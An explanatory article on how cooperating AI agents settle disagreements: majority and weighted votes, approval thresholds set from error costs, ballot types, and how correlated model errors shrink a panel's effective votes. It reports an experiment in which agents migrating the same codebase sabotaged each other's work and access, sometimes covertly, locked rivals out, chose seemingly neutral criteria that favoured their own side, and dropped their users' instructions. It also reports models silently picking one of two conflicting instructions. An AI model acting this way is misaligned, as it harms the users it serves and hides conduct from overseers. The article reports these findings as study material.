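# Settling disagreements between cooperating AI agents by hierarchy, weighted voting and repeated rounds

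## What it means for cooperating agents to disagree

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that works on a task over many steps, can use tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and can send messages to other agents. Developers often put several agents on one task. Sometimes the agents divide the work, and sometimes they all do the same work so that one may notice what another overlooked. Either way, their answers, verdicts or plans can conflict. A company cannot both release software and hold it back, so it needs a decision rule, which is a procedure for turning conflicting outputs into one decision. For example, the agents can vote, or one agent can read what the others wrote and make the final decision.

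Which rule works depends a good deal on what the agents disagree about. They may disagree about a fact or about how good something is, or they may have instructions that no single outcome can satisfy. Voting works far better for disputes over facts than for conflicting instructions.

### Five reviewers and one code change

Code review is a convenient example. A reviewer checks a change to a program for mistakes before it goes live. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub now offer agents that check code changes for security flaws. Suppose a company has five reviewer agents. Each reads the same proposed change and returns "approve" or "reject", and a decision rule turns the five verdicts into one.

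A wrong outcome is either a false acceptance, which approves something bad, such as an unsafe change, or a false rejection, which refuses something good. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured both for six language models that judged whether short Python and Java programs met a written requirement. When the prompt requested only a verdict, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. If 10% of submissions are buggy, a reviewer with those rates rejects about 33 correct programs and accepts one buggy program per thousand submissions.

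Real vulnerabilities in large projects are much harder to catch. Yang and colleagues gave eight frontier models 265 past changes to Firefox, OpenSSL and other widely used software, each containing a known security flaw. A model got credit only if it explained the flaw's cause. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the weakest 32.5%. In 68% of the misses, the agent did report a problem in a file that held the flaw, but argued for a different mechanism. Such an agent might vote to reject the change for the wrong reason, so a miss in this test is not quite the same as a false acceptance. A rule that counts only verdicts would treat that vote the same as one based on a sound diagnosis.

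The two errors are rarely equally harmful. A false rejection means some extra checking for a programmer, while a false acceptance puts a flaw into running software, where Yang and colleagues point out it can persist for years. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority before anything goes live. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes using several independent reviewing agents, all of which must agree before sign-off.

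The extra reviewers help less when they make the same mistakes. Errors are independent if, among cases of a given kind (such as unsafe changes), knowing that one agent erred doesn't help predict whether another did. Errors are correlated if agents err on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose each of the five reviewers misses one unsafe change in five. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss the same change is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10,000. If they always err together, the chance is one in five, the same as with a single reviewer.

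The models' errors in Yang and colleagues' results were far from independent. The four best models each found about three-quarters of the 265 flaws. Even if the other four had all been as weak as the weakest, independent errors would have left only about 0.2 flaws that every model missed, but all eight missed 23. Much of this overlap may reflect difficulty, since models can miss the same flaw just because it is hard for any reader to find. Common origins matter too. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents built on the same model came online together to write a game, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. *The End of Code Review* raises the concern that a model family checking its own code may overlook the flaws it tends to write.

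### Facts, judgements and instructions

Whether the proposed change lets an outsider read another customer's records is a question of fact, and the answer does not depend on what the five reviewers conclude. Each verdict is therefore evidence about the change, like one reading from an imperfect instrument. If each reviewer is right more often than wrong, and their errors fall on different changes, then when one reviewer is wrong the others tend to be right, so the majority verdict is usually correct.

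Reviewers judging whether a change is readable enough to maintain may agree on every fact about the code and still differ, because they apply different standards. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) gives a pure case in its taxonomy of conflicts, in which a model must judge which of two poems is better. A vote still produces an answer to such questions, but it measures the spread of opinion in the panel, and a different panel might reasonably decide the other way. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) goes further and argues that in value-laden tasks disagreement may be a stable property of the case. In its check on content moderation, one pattern of disagreement among agents tracked normative conflict among people more closely than the other patterns did, information that a bare majority verdict discards.

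Matters of quality also tend to involve more than two options, and then the method of counting can affect the result. Suppose the five agents rank three possible repairs, A, B and C. Two agents rank them A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. Counting first choices puts C last, with one vote against two each for A and B. Yet three of the five agents prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, list this among the known defects of plurality voting, the rule under which the option with the most first choices wins. They also cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 proof that no voting system meets every reasonable requirement at once.

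Incompatible instructions cause a different kind of disagreement. Suppose one manager tells an agent to rewrite a program in Rust, while two other managers tell their own agents to rewrite it in Go and in TypeScript. If each agent votes for its own language, the result is a tie. If the first manager then starts two more agents with the Rust instruction, Rust wins with three of the five votes, although nothing has changed about which manager is entitled to decide. The votes reflect only how many agents each manager started. Some other fact, such as who owns the program, may settle the matter, and agents could usefully pool what they know about that fact, which a count of instructions does not reveal.

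In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict, where their goals differ. They stress that making each agent faithful to the person it serves does not prevent conflict if those people want different things. More accurate reviewers would help with the security question, but making the agents more obedient would, if anything, make the dispute over Rust worse.

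Some evidence suggests that the mix of these disagreements changes as models improve. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) examined agents that had to agree on moves across a grid. It separated factual disputes, such as what a cell contained or whether a move was legal, from disputes over strategy or how to label rows and columns. Factual disputes were most likely among models of medium strength, while non-factual ones became more common as capability increased. The study covered one task, and the two graders who classified the conversations agreed only moderately about which disputes were non-factual. Still, the trend is plausible, and it suggests that better models will not eliminate the non-factual disputes, which are harder to settle.

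### When nobody has written a rule

Even a single agent has to handle contradictory instructions, and which one it follows often depends on how they happen to be laid out. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) pairs of instructions that excluded each other. The models followed the first instruction between 72% and 95% of the time when both were in one message. That fell to between 23% and 63% when the instructions came in separate messages. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that settled on one instruction flagged or hedged the conflict, so the person whose instruction was not followed would seldom have learned of it.

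Two agents' instructions may clash even when one solution would satisfy both. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied such cases in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In a simplified example, one programmer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants the option of descending order, and each sends an agent to rewrite the same line. A single agent given both requirements (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, in this part of the study) satisfied both in 62% of these tasks. Two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, did so in 16%. When they were told about each other, the figure was 26%, a difference that could be due to chance, and with the best of several messaging arrangements it was 32%. When one agent finished before the other began, both requirements were met in 54% of the tasks.

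In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets. Neither agent had made a mistake that a reviewer could vote down. Picking a winner would have served only one programmer when a solution that served both was available, so the agents needed to combine the requests. Taking turns helped because the second agent could see the first one's code, but it also gave an advantage to the agent that moved last. Agents overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of hand-offs when they could see the history of earlier edits, compared with 15% when they couldn't.

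In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic researchers started three instances of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to migrate one backend (the server side of an application) from Python to a different language. No instance knew at first that the others existed. The researchers observed the instances over four hours, in 120 episodes for each model.

With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another's work and access, sometimes covertly. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one agent refused to go on, and in a truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. Some episodes never settled. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force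 or stayed unsettled. With Mythos 5, a much stronger model, 98% ended in a truce.

The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force and only later reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that the ability to make peace does not simply rise with other capabilities, since a more capable agent can also take forceful action faster. Behaviour in a real deployment prompted the test, but the researchers built the contradiction into the task, so the experiment does not estimate how often such clashes arise in ordinary use.

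Many of the truces ended with a request for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents instead agreed to run a performance contest between the languages and let the winner keep the codebase. This replaced the question of whose instruction should prevail with the factual, measurable question of which program runs faster. Somebody still had to choose the measure, and the Rust agent's reasoning showed it looking for criteria that would appear neutral and probably favour Rust. The losing agents conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions. That would have been a defect even in a fair contest, since no user had agreed that speed should decide.

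### The main families of rule

Most designers write a rule for settling disagreements, and most of these rules belong to a few families. In a vote, every agent's answer counts equally and the option with enough support wins. In a weighted vote, the system multiplies each agent's vote by a weight that usually represents reliability or confidence. In a hierarchy, a supervisor agent receives the others' outputs and has the authority to decide or to send work back. In repeated rounds, the agents vote again, or read one another's answers and revise their own, until they agree or reach a limit.

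Suppose the five reviewers split three to two in favour of a change. A simple majority vote deploys it. A weighted vote may block it if the two who objected have the better record. A supervisor may read the objections and find one of them decisive. Another round may persuade the three to object, which would keep an unsafe change out, or persuade the two to approve, which would let it through.

In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) counted how often researchers use each approach. They reviewed 141 studies from 2023 to 2025 in which agents exchange arguments over several rounds, and found 151 distinct designs. The studies explained how the final answer is reached for only 97 of these designs, so the shares below cover only those.

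| How the system reaches its final answer | Share of the 97 designs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.4% |
| Consensus: agents discuss until all agree | 20.6% |
| Argument evaluation: a judge weighs the arguments | 13.4% |
| Scoring: agents rate the options and the best total wins | 10.3% |
| Weighted vote | 5.2% |
| Average of numerical answers | 4.1% |

The survey also records who has the authority to decide across all 151 designs. The group decides collectively in 52.3% of them, and a judge, which is a kind of supervisor, decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% try to reach a collective answer first and use a judge if that fails. Collective decisions are most common in mathematics and logic, where an answer is right or wrong, while judges are typical in subjective work such as evaluating texts. An earlier count by Zhao and colleagues, covering 52 systems up to 2024, found that a single deciding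 agent was the most common arrangement, followed by plurality voting.

None of this shows that majority voting works best. Motger and colleagues say that the field settled on its usual design by convention, without systematic comparison, and *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) criticizes researchers for mostly comparing their systems with a single agent and rarely with one another. The survey covers only systems with several rounds of discussion, so it cannot show how common repeated rounds are, and it leaves out panels that vote once without talking, as the five reviewers might. It also covers only agents that work together on the same task, which excludes disputes like the one over Anthropic's backend, where each agent had a different task.

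## Majority votes and approval thresholds

A company can use elementary probability to work out how much a majority vote can improve on a single reviewer, and when it should require more than a majority.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. He assumed that a question has two possible answers, that each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, and that the voters' errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises each time two voters join an odd-sized group, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, that chance falls as the group grows.

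The calculation uses the binomial distribution. The probability that exactly s of n voters are right is

C(n, s) × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to pick s voters out of n. Take five agents that are each right 80% of the time. The chance that all five are right is 0.8^5, or 0.328. The chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2, or 0.410, and for exactly three it is 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2, or 0.205. A majority needs at least three, so the panel is right 94.2% of the time. Three such agents would reach 89.6%, and eleven would reach 98.8%.

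Adding two voters can change the result only when one side leads by a single vote. Both newcomers must be right to overturn a wrong majority, and both must be wrong to overturn a right one. If each voter is right with probability p, the newcomers are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overturn a right one, which is four times as likely when p is 0.8. When p is 0.4, they are more likely to overturn a right result, and a majority of five is right only 31.7% of the time.

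A code reviewer has two accuracy figures, one for good changes and one for bad changes, and the theorem applies to each separately. A reviewer can be right about most changes and still miss most of the bad ones. The weakest model in Yang and colleagues' test found only 32.5% of the known flaws. Suppose five such reviewers err independently, and each rejects a flawed change only if it finds the flaw. A majority vote would then block about 20% of the flawed changes, fewer than a single reviewer would. If the company required all five to approve, it would block 86%.

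### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. Language model researchers usually call this majority voting too, although the rule is plurality voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that the correct answer need only be the most likely one, even if each agent gives it well under half the time.

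Let N be the number of agents and K the number of possible answers. Let Δ (delta) be the margin, meaning the probability that an agent gives the correct answer minus the probability that it gives the most popular wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote selects the correct answer with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

The proof compares each answer's share of the votes with the probability that an agent gives that answer. A wrong answer can get as many votes as the correct one only if the shares differ from the probabilities by at least Δ in total. A gap that big is unlikely in a large group of independent voters, and a standard inequality gives an upper bound on its probability.

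The margin matters more than accuracy alone. Suppose each of five agents gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With ties broken at random, the correct answer wins 51% of the time, compared with 40% for a single agent. If the agents are still right 40% of the time but all their errors fall on the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins only 32% of the time.

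The formula gives a very conservative lower bound on the chance that the vote is correct. With four answers and a margin of 0.2, it guarantees nothing for 100 agents or fewer, and it needs about 1,000 to guarantee 99%. A direct estimate gives about 99% with only 100 agents. Choi and colleagues also derived a bound that works for panels of any size when each agent is right more than half the time. For five agents with 80% accuracy, it guarantees 59%, while the exact figure is 94.2%. For small panels, the binomial sum is therefore the better calculation, and the theorem is more useful for explaining what drives reliability.

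The same researchers tested voting with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. On arithmetic problems, one copy was right 81.4% of the time and the vote 99%. When the task was to pick the more helpful and less harmful of two texts, one copy scored 47.7% and the vote 48.7%. This fits the theorem, since a sum has many possible wrong answers and a choice between two texts has only one. Across all seven tests, voting raised average accuracy from 72.1% to 76.9%, before any discussion among the agents.

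However, the margin is specific to each question. If a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, adding copies of the model makes the wrong result more certain.

### Requiring more or fewer approvals

Condorcet's theorem counts every error the same. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz separated the two kinds of error in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which studies how organisations choose projects. It compares a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. Nobody in this kind of hierarchy can overrule a rejection from below, whereas a supervisor agent might.

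Suppose from here on that each code reviewer approves a good change with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.25, and that errors are independent. A hierarchy of two reviewers accepts 64% of good changes and 6.3% of bad ones, while a polyarchy of two accepts 96% and 43.8%.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, treated hierarchies and polyarchies as special cases of a k-of-n rule, under which a panel of n members accepts a project if at least k approve. With five reviewers, k = 1 gives the same decisions as a polyarchy, k = 3 is a majority and k = 5 is unanimity. Raising k always reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections.

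A hierarchy and a unanimous committee reach the same decisions, but the hierarchy needs fewer reviews on average. The committee reviews every change five times, while the hierarchy can stop at the first rejection. With the figures above, the hierarchy averages 3.4 reviews for a good change and 1.3 for a bad one.

### Choosing the threshold from the costs

To choose k, a company has to put the two errors on one scale. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use this measure of loss:

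loss = share of good changes rejected + κ × share of bad changes accepted.

κ (kappa) is the ratio of bad to good changes, multiplied by the harm of a false acceptance relative to that of a false rejection. If one change in ten is bad, κ is 1 when a false acceptance does 9 times as much harm as a false rejection, 10 when it does 90 times as much, and 100 when it does 900 times as much.

The table applies this to the five reviewers. The lowest loss in each of the last three columns is in bold.

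| Approvals required | Good changes accepted | Bad changes accepted | Loss, κ = 1 | Loss, κ = 10 | Loss, κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 76.3% | 0.76 | 7.63 | 76.27 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 36.7% | 0.37 | 3.68 | 36.73 |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 94.2% | 10.4% | **0.16** | 1.09 | 10.41 |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 1.6% | 0.28 | **0.42** | 1.83 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 32.8% | 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.68 | **0.77** |

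A majority is best when κ is 1, four approvals when it is 10, and unanimity when it is 100. Stricter thresholds reject many more good changes. Among 1,000 submissions of which 100 are bad, a majority vote rejects about 52 good changes and accepts 10 bad ones. Unanimity rejects about 605 good changes and accepts roughly one bad change per 10,000 submissions.

The switching points depend on how much evidence each vote provides. An approval is 3.2 times (0.8/0.25) as likely for a good change as for a bad one, so it multiplies the odds that the change is good by that amount. A rejection multiplies them by about 0.27 (0.2/0.75). Three approvals and two rejections therefore multiply the odds by 2.3, four approvals and one rejection by 28, and five approvals by 336. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the company minimises its loss by accepting a change whenever this product is at least κ.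 For these reviewers, a majority is best while κ is between about 0.2 and 2.3, four approvals are best up to 28, and unanimity is best above that.

Once κ exceeds 336, even five approvals are too little evidence, and the company would lose less by refusing every change. It then needs better reviewers or more of them. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a larger committee should require more approvals, though the threshold should rise by less than the number of members added. With nine reviewers and κ at 100, the best threshold is seven. The panel then accepts 73.8% of good changes, about as many as under the four-of-five rule, but only 0.13% of bad ones. Its loss is 0.40, roughly half the loss when five reviewers must all approve. This assumes that the four new reviewers err independently, and correlated errors would shrink the gain.

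A company can narrow its choice of approval threshold without knowing its reviewers' exact error rates. Under Sah and Stiglitz's result, the threshold should be at least a majority if κ is above 1 and reviewers are more prone to false acceptance than to false rejection. It should be at most a majority if κ is below 1 and reviewers are more prone to false rejection.

Li and Hai tested loss-based thresholds on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, ranging from small open-weight models to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The models approved or rejected factual claims, worked solutions to maths problems, short programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai used half of the cases to estimate error rates and correlations and pick thresholds for panels of three to nine agents, then measured the loss on the other half. Compared with a majority vote, thresholds chosen as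 if errors were independent cut the average loss by 12.9%, and thresholds that accounted for correlated errors cut it by 15.7%.

So most of the benefit came from considering the harm of errors at all, which is easy to do. The test only covered κ from 0.25 to 4, so it doesn't show how well the method works where a false acceptance is far more harmful. It also relied on cases with known answers. A company would need a similar set of its own past changes to estimate how often its reviewers err. It would also need a defensible figure for the harm each error does.

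### Turning written answers into votes

These voting rules depend on software correctly identifying each agent's vote. Li and Hai asked agents for a single word, then searched each reply for "approve" or "reject" and, failing that, for words with a similar meaning. The search could not classify 1,149 replies, which they counted as rejections. A later check classified 149 of these as approvals and one as a rejection, and found no clear verdict in the other 999.

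Counting unclear replies as rejections makes sense when false acceptances cause serious problems. If approval must be unanimous, however, one reviewer that often replies in the wrong format can block nearly everything. Companies should track unreadable replies separately from real objections. Li and Hai dropped a model from a task if more than 15% of its votes there were unreadable.

Free-text answers are harder to count. Suppose three agents correctly answer "1/2", "0.5" and "50%", while two others both answer "0.25". A program that compares the exact text will count one vote for each version of the correct answer and two for the wrong one, so the wrong answer wins. Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by telling every agent to end with its final answer in a fixed format, and by showing them an example of how a number or a multiple-choice letter should look.

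For answers with no standard form, Choi and colleagues suggest grouping texts that mean the same thing, for instance with a numerical measure of similarity. The developer then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as the same. A standard that is too strict splits the votes for one answer, and one that is too loose merges answers that differ in substance. For example, two bug reports can name the same file and use similar words but blame different mechanisms. Voting may not work at all for some outputs. For summaries of news articles, Choi and colleagues held no vote and reported the best agent's score.

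An approve-or-reject vote with a fixed threshold always gives a result, because anything short of k approvals is a rejection. A vote among several possible answers can tie, and the system then has to draw lots, ask the agents again or fall back on a default. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), tied agents discussed the question for another round and voted again. If there was still no winner at the round limit, the system used the first agent's answer. That is convenient in a benchmark, but it lets one agent decide the cases where the group is most divided. When acting wrongly is much worse than waiting, a safer default is to leave things as they are.

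### Ballots for choosing among plans

When agents choose among several plans, the developer also decides how much each agent can express on its ballot. Kaesberg tried four kinds of ballot with language models. The table shows the result of each for the earlier example, in which five agents ranked three repairs. Two agents ranked them A, C, B; two ranked them B, C, A; and one ranked them C, A, B.

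| Ballot | What each agent submits | Outcome for the three repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One vote for one option | A and B tie with two votes each |
| Ranked | All options in order; the lowest sum of ranks wins | C wins with 9, against 10 for A and 11 for B |
| Approval | Every option it finds acceptable | C wins with five approvals if each agent approves its top two |
| Cumulative | Up to 25 points, divided as it likes | A wins with 50 points if A's and B's supporters give their favourite 20 and C 5, while C's supporter gives C 15 and A 10 |

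The agents' preferences are the same in every row, but the result is a tie, a win for C or a win for A, depending on the ballot. A ranked ballot favours a compromise that nobody ranks last. A cumulative ballot also reflects how strongly an agent prefers one option, but this is useful only if 20 points mean the same from every agent.

Approval voting performed poorly in Kaesberg's experiments, which used Llama 3 models from 2024. On a broad test of knowledge with the smaller model, simple voting produced a winner at the first attempt 99.3% of the time, compared with 26.7% for approval voting. With approval voting, 59% of discussions ran to the last permitted round. Kaesberg attributes this to the agents' tendency to agree with one another and approve too many answers, which led to ties.

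The other three ballots gave similar results. On questions that take several steps of reasoning, the larger model scored 81.2% with simple votes, 80.3% with ranked votes and 80.0% with cumulative votes. Newer models may be more selective about what they approve, but developers should check how many options each agent tends to approve before using approval ballots.

### Cycles and strategic votes

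Sometimes a group has no consistent preference that a ballot could find. Suppose three agents must respond to a fault in running software by patching it, restoring the previous version or switching the feature off. Their rankings are as follows:

- Agent 1: patch, restore, switch off
- Agent 2: restore, switch off, patch
- Agent 3: switch off, patch, restore

Two of the three agents prefer patching to restoring, two prefer restoring to switching off, and two prefer switching off to patching. This is a Condorcet cycle. Whichever plan the group chooses, there is another that a majority prefers. Ranked ballots do not help, because every plan has the same sum of ranks.

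If the system compares the plans two at a time, the order of comparison decides the winner, so the program that schedules the votes controls the outcome even though it has no vote. If patching and restoring are compared first, patching wins and then loses to switching off. If restoring and switching off are compared first, restoring wins and then loses to patching. If each of three agents ranked three plans at random, a cycle would occur in one case out of 18, and cycles become more common as the number of plans grows. A system that compares plans in pairs should check for cycles and report them, because otherwise the final majority will look like a genuine preference.

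The same example shows how an agent can gain by voting against its real preference. Suppose each of the three agents votes for one plan and the system breaks a three-way tie in favour of patching. If all vote honestly, each plan gets one vote and patching wins, which is Agent 2's last choice. If Agent 2 instead votes to switch the feature off, that plan wins by two votes to one, and Agent 2 gets its second choice.

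In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that an agent's best ballot can depend on how the others vote. This holds for every voting procedure that leaves nothing to chance, has at least three possible outcomes and gives no single agent the power to dictate the result. Better ballot design therefore cannot guarantee honest votes on three or more plans. Agents that share a goal have less reason to misreport their preferences than agents that serve different users, such as those in Anthropic's migration experiment.

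A vote to approve or reject has only two outcomes, so Gibbard's theorem does not apply to it. An agent that wants a change accepted can do no better than approve it. But if the threshold is wrong, agents that all want the correct decision may have a reason to vote against their own judgement.

Suppose all five reviewers must approve a change. Each reviewer's vote then affects the result only when the other four approve. If κ is 10, a reviewer with doubts should still approve in that case, because four approvals and one doubtful reading multiply the odds that the change is good by 28, which is more than κ. But if all five reviewers reason this way, they approve whatever their doubts, and requiring unanimity gives no protection. If κ is 100, the same evidence is not enough, and a doubtful reviewer should reject. So a company that sets its threshold from the costs also removes this reason for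 reviewers to hide their doubts.

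## Shared errors and what they do to a vote

The calculations for majority votes and approval thresholds assumed that reviewers err independently. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a real panel gives much less protection than calculated.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work, and each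 version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were each right on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. If all 27 had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and did not think the specification was to blame. They also suggested that ordinary testing may catch one-off mistakes more readily than shared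 misconceptions.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

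Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. A majority vote of three can correct a mistake that one program makes alone, but not a fault that two of them share.

### Why models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a May 2026 paper on forecasting, compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, though the comparison cannot separate them. The correlations probably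 overstate the models' shared flaws, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models, drawn from hundreds, gave the same answer when both were wrong. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer, the same base architecture or a similar size, and for more accurate models. A company that upgrades all its reviewers may therefore have fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may coincide.

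Sometimes a question includes a wrong answer that models are especially likely to choose. *VakyArth* (2026) tested whether models understand implied meaning in Indian languages, and its multiple-choice questions included the literal reading as a wrong option. When models erred, they picked the literal reading 59.1% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced 33.3%. When errors concentrate on one option like this, the correct answer's lead over that option shrinks, and plurality voting depends on that lead.

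### The effective number of votes

A standard formula converts a correlated panel into an equivalent number of independent voters. Suppose n agents judge many cases, and for each agent we record 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. Let every agent's record have the same variance v, and let r be the average correlation between two agents' records. The share of the panel that errs then varies from case to case with variance

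v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

With independent errors this would be v/n. The extra term appears because each agent's record also varies together with those of the other n − 1 agents. A panel of m independent agents would have variance v/m, so setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Five reviewers with r = 0.3 count as m = 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent votes. As the panel grows, m approaches 1/r, so at this correlation no panel can count as more than about 3.3 independent votes.

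In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges with the same average correlation would have been equivalent to almost two.

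To measure how much the correlation reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated judges that had the same error patterns but voted independently. The table compares their accuracy with that of the real panel and its best member.

| Task | Effective votes | Real panel | Best single judge | Independent panel (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
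| Relation between two sentences, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The simulation allowed for some sentence pairs being harder than others, but these differences explained only 6.8% of the gap in the main set. It measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may find different pairs hard, so difficulty may also explain some of the remaining gap.

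All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Nine independent judges would have been right about 99.98% of the time when they all agreed. This is the most worrying result for a company that requires unanimity. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where any judge dissented.

Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "wrong" verdicts may be defensible. But this ambiguity cannot explain all the shared errors, because on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456 and lowering the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

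Kohli tried weighting each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy and using the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates reliability from the votes alone. Across the four tasks, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. In the main set, accuracy weighting raised the score from 72.0% to 72.2%, and Dawid-Skene lowered it to 70.7%.

Other panels have similarly few effective votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 judges, which caps a panel of any size at between 1.4 and 2.0 effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked product data were equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes. That panel still beat every one of its members, so voting can help even when the effective number is low. A low number mainly means that adding another judge to a panel of that size improves the result very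 little.

### The limit for very large panels

The effective number describes how much a panel's error share varies, but it does not directly give the chance that a majority is wrong. Li and Hai calculate that chance with a model in which each agent has a hidden score for every case:

score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε.

W represents how misleading the case is for all the agents, and ε is the part specific to one agent. Both follow a standard normal distribution. An agent that is right with probability p errs when its score exceeds Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

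The latent correlation, ρ (rho), is the correlation between two agents' hidden scores. It differs from r, the correlation between their recorded errors. When agents are 80% accurate, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of only about 0.37, so using one in a formula meant for the other gives badly wrong answers.

In a very large panel, the agent-specific parts cancel out, since about half of them are above zero and half below. The majority then errs whenever √ρ × W exceeds the cutoff, which happens with probability

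Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ).

For agents that are 80% accurate, the cutoff is 0.842. With ρ = 0.6, W must exceed 0.842/√0.6, or 1.087, which a standard normal variable does 13.9% of the time. Adding more of these agents therefore cannot bring the majority's error rate below about 14%, compared with 20% for one agent.

| Latent correlation | Error rate of a very large majority, if each agent errs 20% of the time |
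|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.2% |
| 0.6 | 13.9% |
| 0.9 | 18.8% |

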